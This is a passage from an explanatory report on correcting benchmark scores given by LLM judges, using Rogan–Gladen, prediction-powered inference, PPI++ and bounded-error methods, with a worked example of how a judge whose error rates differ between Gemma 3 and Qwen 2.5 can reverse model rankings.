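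Lee and colleagues calculate that the judge is worth using only if its sensitivity and specificity are above about 85%, assuming the two are equal and it can grade an unlimited number of answers. When both rates are 95%, the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people alone for any true accuracy from about 6% to 94%.

They then tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier chat benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

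Graders with a reference answer can do much better. On the hardest mathematics set in the section on judges, Math-Verify followed by a small trained verifier accepted about 98% of correct answers and 3% or 4% of wrong ones. These rates give a J of about 0.94 and would change a score by at most about four points.

### When the grader makes different errors for each model

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves a lot of human work. This is safe only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for each model.

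Suppose model A is right 55% of the time and model B 50%. The judge accepts 90% of B's correct answers but only 80% of A's, perhaps because A writes its formulas in an unusual form. It accepts 30% of the wrong answers from either model. A then scores 57.5% and B 60%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with B's error rates, A gets 45.8% and B gets 50%. The correction widens B's lead from 2.5 to 4.2 points, even though A is the better model.

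This happens because, when the judge has the same error rates on both models, the corrected gap is the reported gap divided by J. Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 makes the gap larger but can't change which model is ahead. If the judge has put the wrong model first, the correction exaggerates the mistake.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. The experiment compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The judges had a harder task than in most science benchmarks. They had to decide whether a model's reasoning led to the right option, and they saw the question and the reasoning but not the model's final answer or the key.

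The gaps in the table are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points. The last column uses the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5's answers to correct both models' scores.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Reported gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
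| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges scored it far lower. After the correction it was still 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, and both 95% intervals were entirely on the wrong side of zero.

The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's, even though the two models belong to the same family. Since both judges accepted the same share, the problem may lie in Gemma 3's responses, some of which may have contained too little reasoning to judge without the final answer.

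In mathematics the two models were practically tied, and the differences in J were small enough to be chance, so an evaluator who compared only J would have had no clear warning. Sensitivity did not differ clearly between the models with Gemma 4 31B, but it did with Mistral Large, which accepted 94.7% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers and 88.7% of Gemma 3's. The corrected scores put Qwen 2.5 significantly ahead with both judges. When two models are this close, even a small difference in error rates can make one falsely appear better.

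Fiedler also tried correcting each model's score with its own error rates. This removed the false certainty but made the biology result useless. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points, because dividing by a J of only 0.09 magnifies every small error in the calibration set.

A reported gap can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's reported gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6 because it had overestimated both models' scores by similar amounts.

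These judges were much less accurate than a good judge with a reference answer, so errors this large are unlikely in most science benchmarks. But a high J doesn't eliminate the problem. Suppose a grader with a J of 0.95 accepts 5% fewer of one model's correct answers than of another's, and the first model is right 90% of the time. Correcting the first model's score with the second model's error rates would then make it nearly five points too low. Rule-based graders have shown this kind of difference, rejecting more correct answers from stronger models.

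### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity at all. The evaluator takes a random sample of the model's answers, has both people and the judge grade them, and subtracts the average difference from the judge's score on the test:

estimate = judge's test score − (judge's calibration score − people's calibration score).

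Suppose people accept 100 of 200 calibration answers and the judge accepts 120. The judge's score is 10 points too high on this sample, so a reported test score of 60% would be corrected to 50%.

A later version, PPI++, lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = people's calibration score + λ(judge's test score − judge's calibration score).

Setting λ to 0 gives the result from people's grades alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, and this λ is lower when the judge is less accurate.

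The table compares the methods for a true accuracy of 50%, with 1,000 test answers and a random calibration sample of 200, of which half are correct. The values come from the variance formulas, and the intervals are at the 95% level.

| Method | Judge with q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 | Judge with both at 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected judge | 60% ± 3.0 | 50% ± 3.1 |
| People alone | 50% ± 6.9 | 50% ± 6.9 |
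| Rogan–Gladen | 50% ± 10.3 | 50% ± 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% ± 6.8 | 50% ± 4.4 |
| PPI++ | 50% ± 5.7 | 50% ± 4.0 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. It ignores that people accepted half of the sample, which is also good evidence about the model's accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen with large samples, unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, no standard method can do better than PPI++ with the best λ.

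No correction can make a poor judge very informative. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the calibration sets had only 41 to 49 votes, and applying the standard formula to those votes alone, without the judge, gives an interval at most 26 points wide. So even with PPI++, the judges seem to have added nothing useful.

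PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's experiment with the same total number of labels. Its estimate of the mathematics gap was within about one point of zero. In biology it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

### Which method survives a change in the data

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wider intervals, because it still works when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers from the test. Suppose the evaluator reuses an old calibration set in which 75% of the answers are correct. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge accepts 75% of that set too, because its errors cancel. Prediction-powered inference therefore makes no correction and leaves the test score at 60%. PPI++ gives about 67%, which is even further from the true 50%, because it relies partly on the calibration set's 75%. Rogan–Gladen takes only the two error rates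 from the calibration set, so it still gives the correct 50%.

Chen and colleagues leave changes of this kind to future work, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the calibration answers are a random sample of the kind of answers in the test. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's error rates stay the same, but Fiedler's results show that these rates can change when the answers come from another model.

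Harder questions can break both assumptions at once, because models get fewer of them right and graders may reject more of the correct answers.

Fiedler shows that when evaluators reuse one model's calibration set for another, PPI++ is unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which makes its estimate identical to Rogan–Gladen's. In the example, both give 0.75 + (0.60 − 0.75)/0.6 = 0.50. The problem of dividing by a small J therefore comes from sharing the calibration set, and choosing a different formula doesn't avoid it.

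For a benchmark, the simplest solution is to have people grade a fresh random sample of each model's answers and then correct the scores with PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when new human grading is impossible and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are the same for all the models.

### Using limits on the judge's errors

Sometimes an evaluator knows only roughly how often a judge errs. If the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75, a reported score of 60% corresponds to a true score between 42% and 58%. Allowing for chance in the choice of questions would widen this range.

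Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits like these to improve an estimate from a small calibration set. Their method considers only error rates within the limits and searches for the combination of true accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed verdicts most likely. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing an implausible result.

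Shen and colleagues take the limits from the calibration labels, so their method still needs human grading, though the limits could instead come from earlier research. They use a 75% interval for each error rate. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers, for example, the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 86% to 93%.

In tests on classifying toxic comments and detecting unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the effect of having people grade 10% more answers. A second version, which groups the answers by how confident the judge was and sets separate limits for each group, reduced the error by up to about 30%. Both versions helped most when there were few human labels.

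Wrong limits bias the result, and more data won't remove the bias if the limits stay fixed. Shen and colleagues show that the method's advantage shrinks as the sample grows, so an evaluator with many labels may do better without limits.

### What evaluators should report

A reader can check or redo the correction only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. For the running example, with PPI++, a good statement might look like this:

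> We estimate the model's accuracy at 50% (95% interval 44% to 56%). The judge accepted 60% of 1,000 answers. Two physicists also graded a random sample of 200 other answers by the same model, without seeing the judge's verdicts or relying on the answer key. The judge accepted 90 of the 100 answers they marked correct and 30 of the 100 they marked wrong. We used PPI++ to correct the score for the judge's errors. The appendix gives the judge's exact version and settings, its full prompt, the 1% numerical tolerance and the results of five repeated runs.

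Comparing models requires the grader's error rates for each model. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J with a confidence interval, and stating which sources of random variation the intervals cover. When J is low or differs clearly between models, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most convenient result.

The judge's version matters because a company may update a model without changing its name. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rechecking the judge against human labels after every update. The exact prompt and answer format matter too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that minor formatting changes and paraphrases can affect verdicts, and that no judge it tested was reliable in every setting.

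Repeated runs can't reveal a systematic error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured responses in a particular position. It also found that a judge's rank can change by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so good results elsewhere can't replace a calibration set from the benchmark being used.

The 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running each question several times, reporting confidence intervals, keeping the judge's logs, and recording model versions, prompts and scoring settings. It mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to make judges' scores more reliable, but doesn't ask for separate error rates for each tested model. Fiedler's biology results are a counterexample to the guide's claim that using the same grader for every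 model ensures that evaluators compare the outputs themselves, not differences in how they are judged.

NIST's draft guide, published for comment in January 2026, has a section on analysing and reporting results. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, deals with a different source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. It uses a statistical model of how questions vary in difficulty to estimate accuracy on questions beyond those in a benchmark, and demonstrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks. An interval for that wider accuracy can still be centred on the wrong value if the grader's verdicts are biased.
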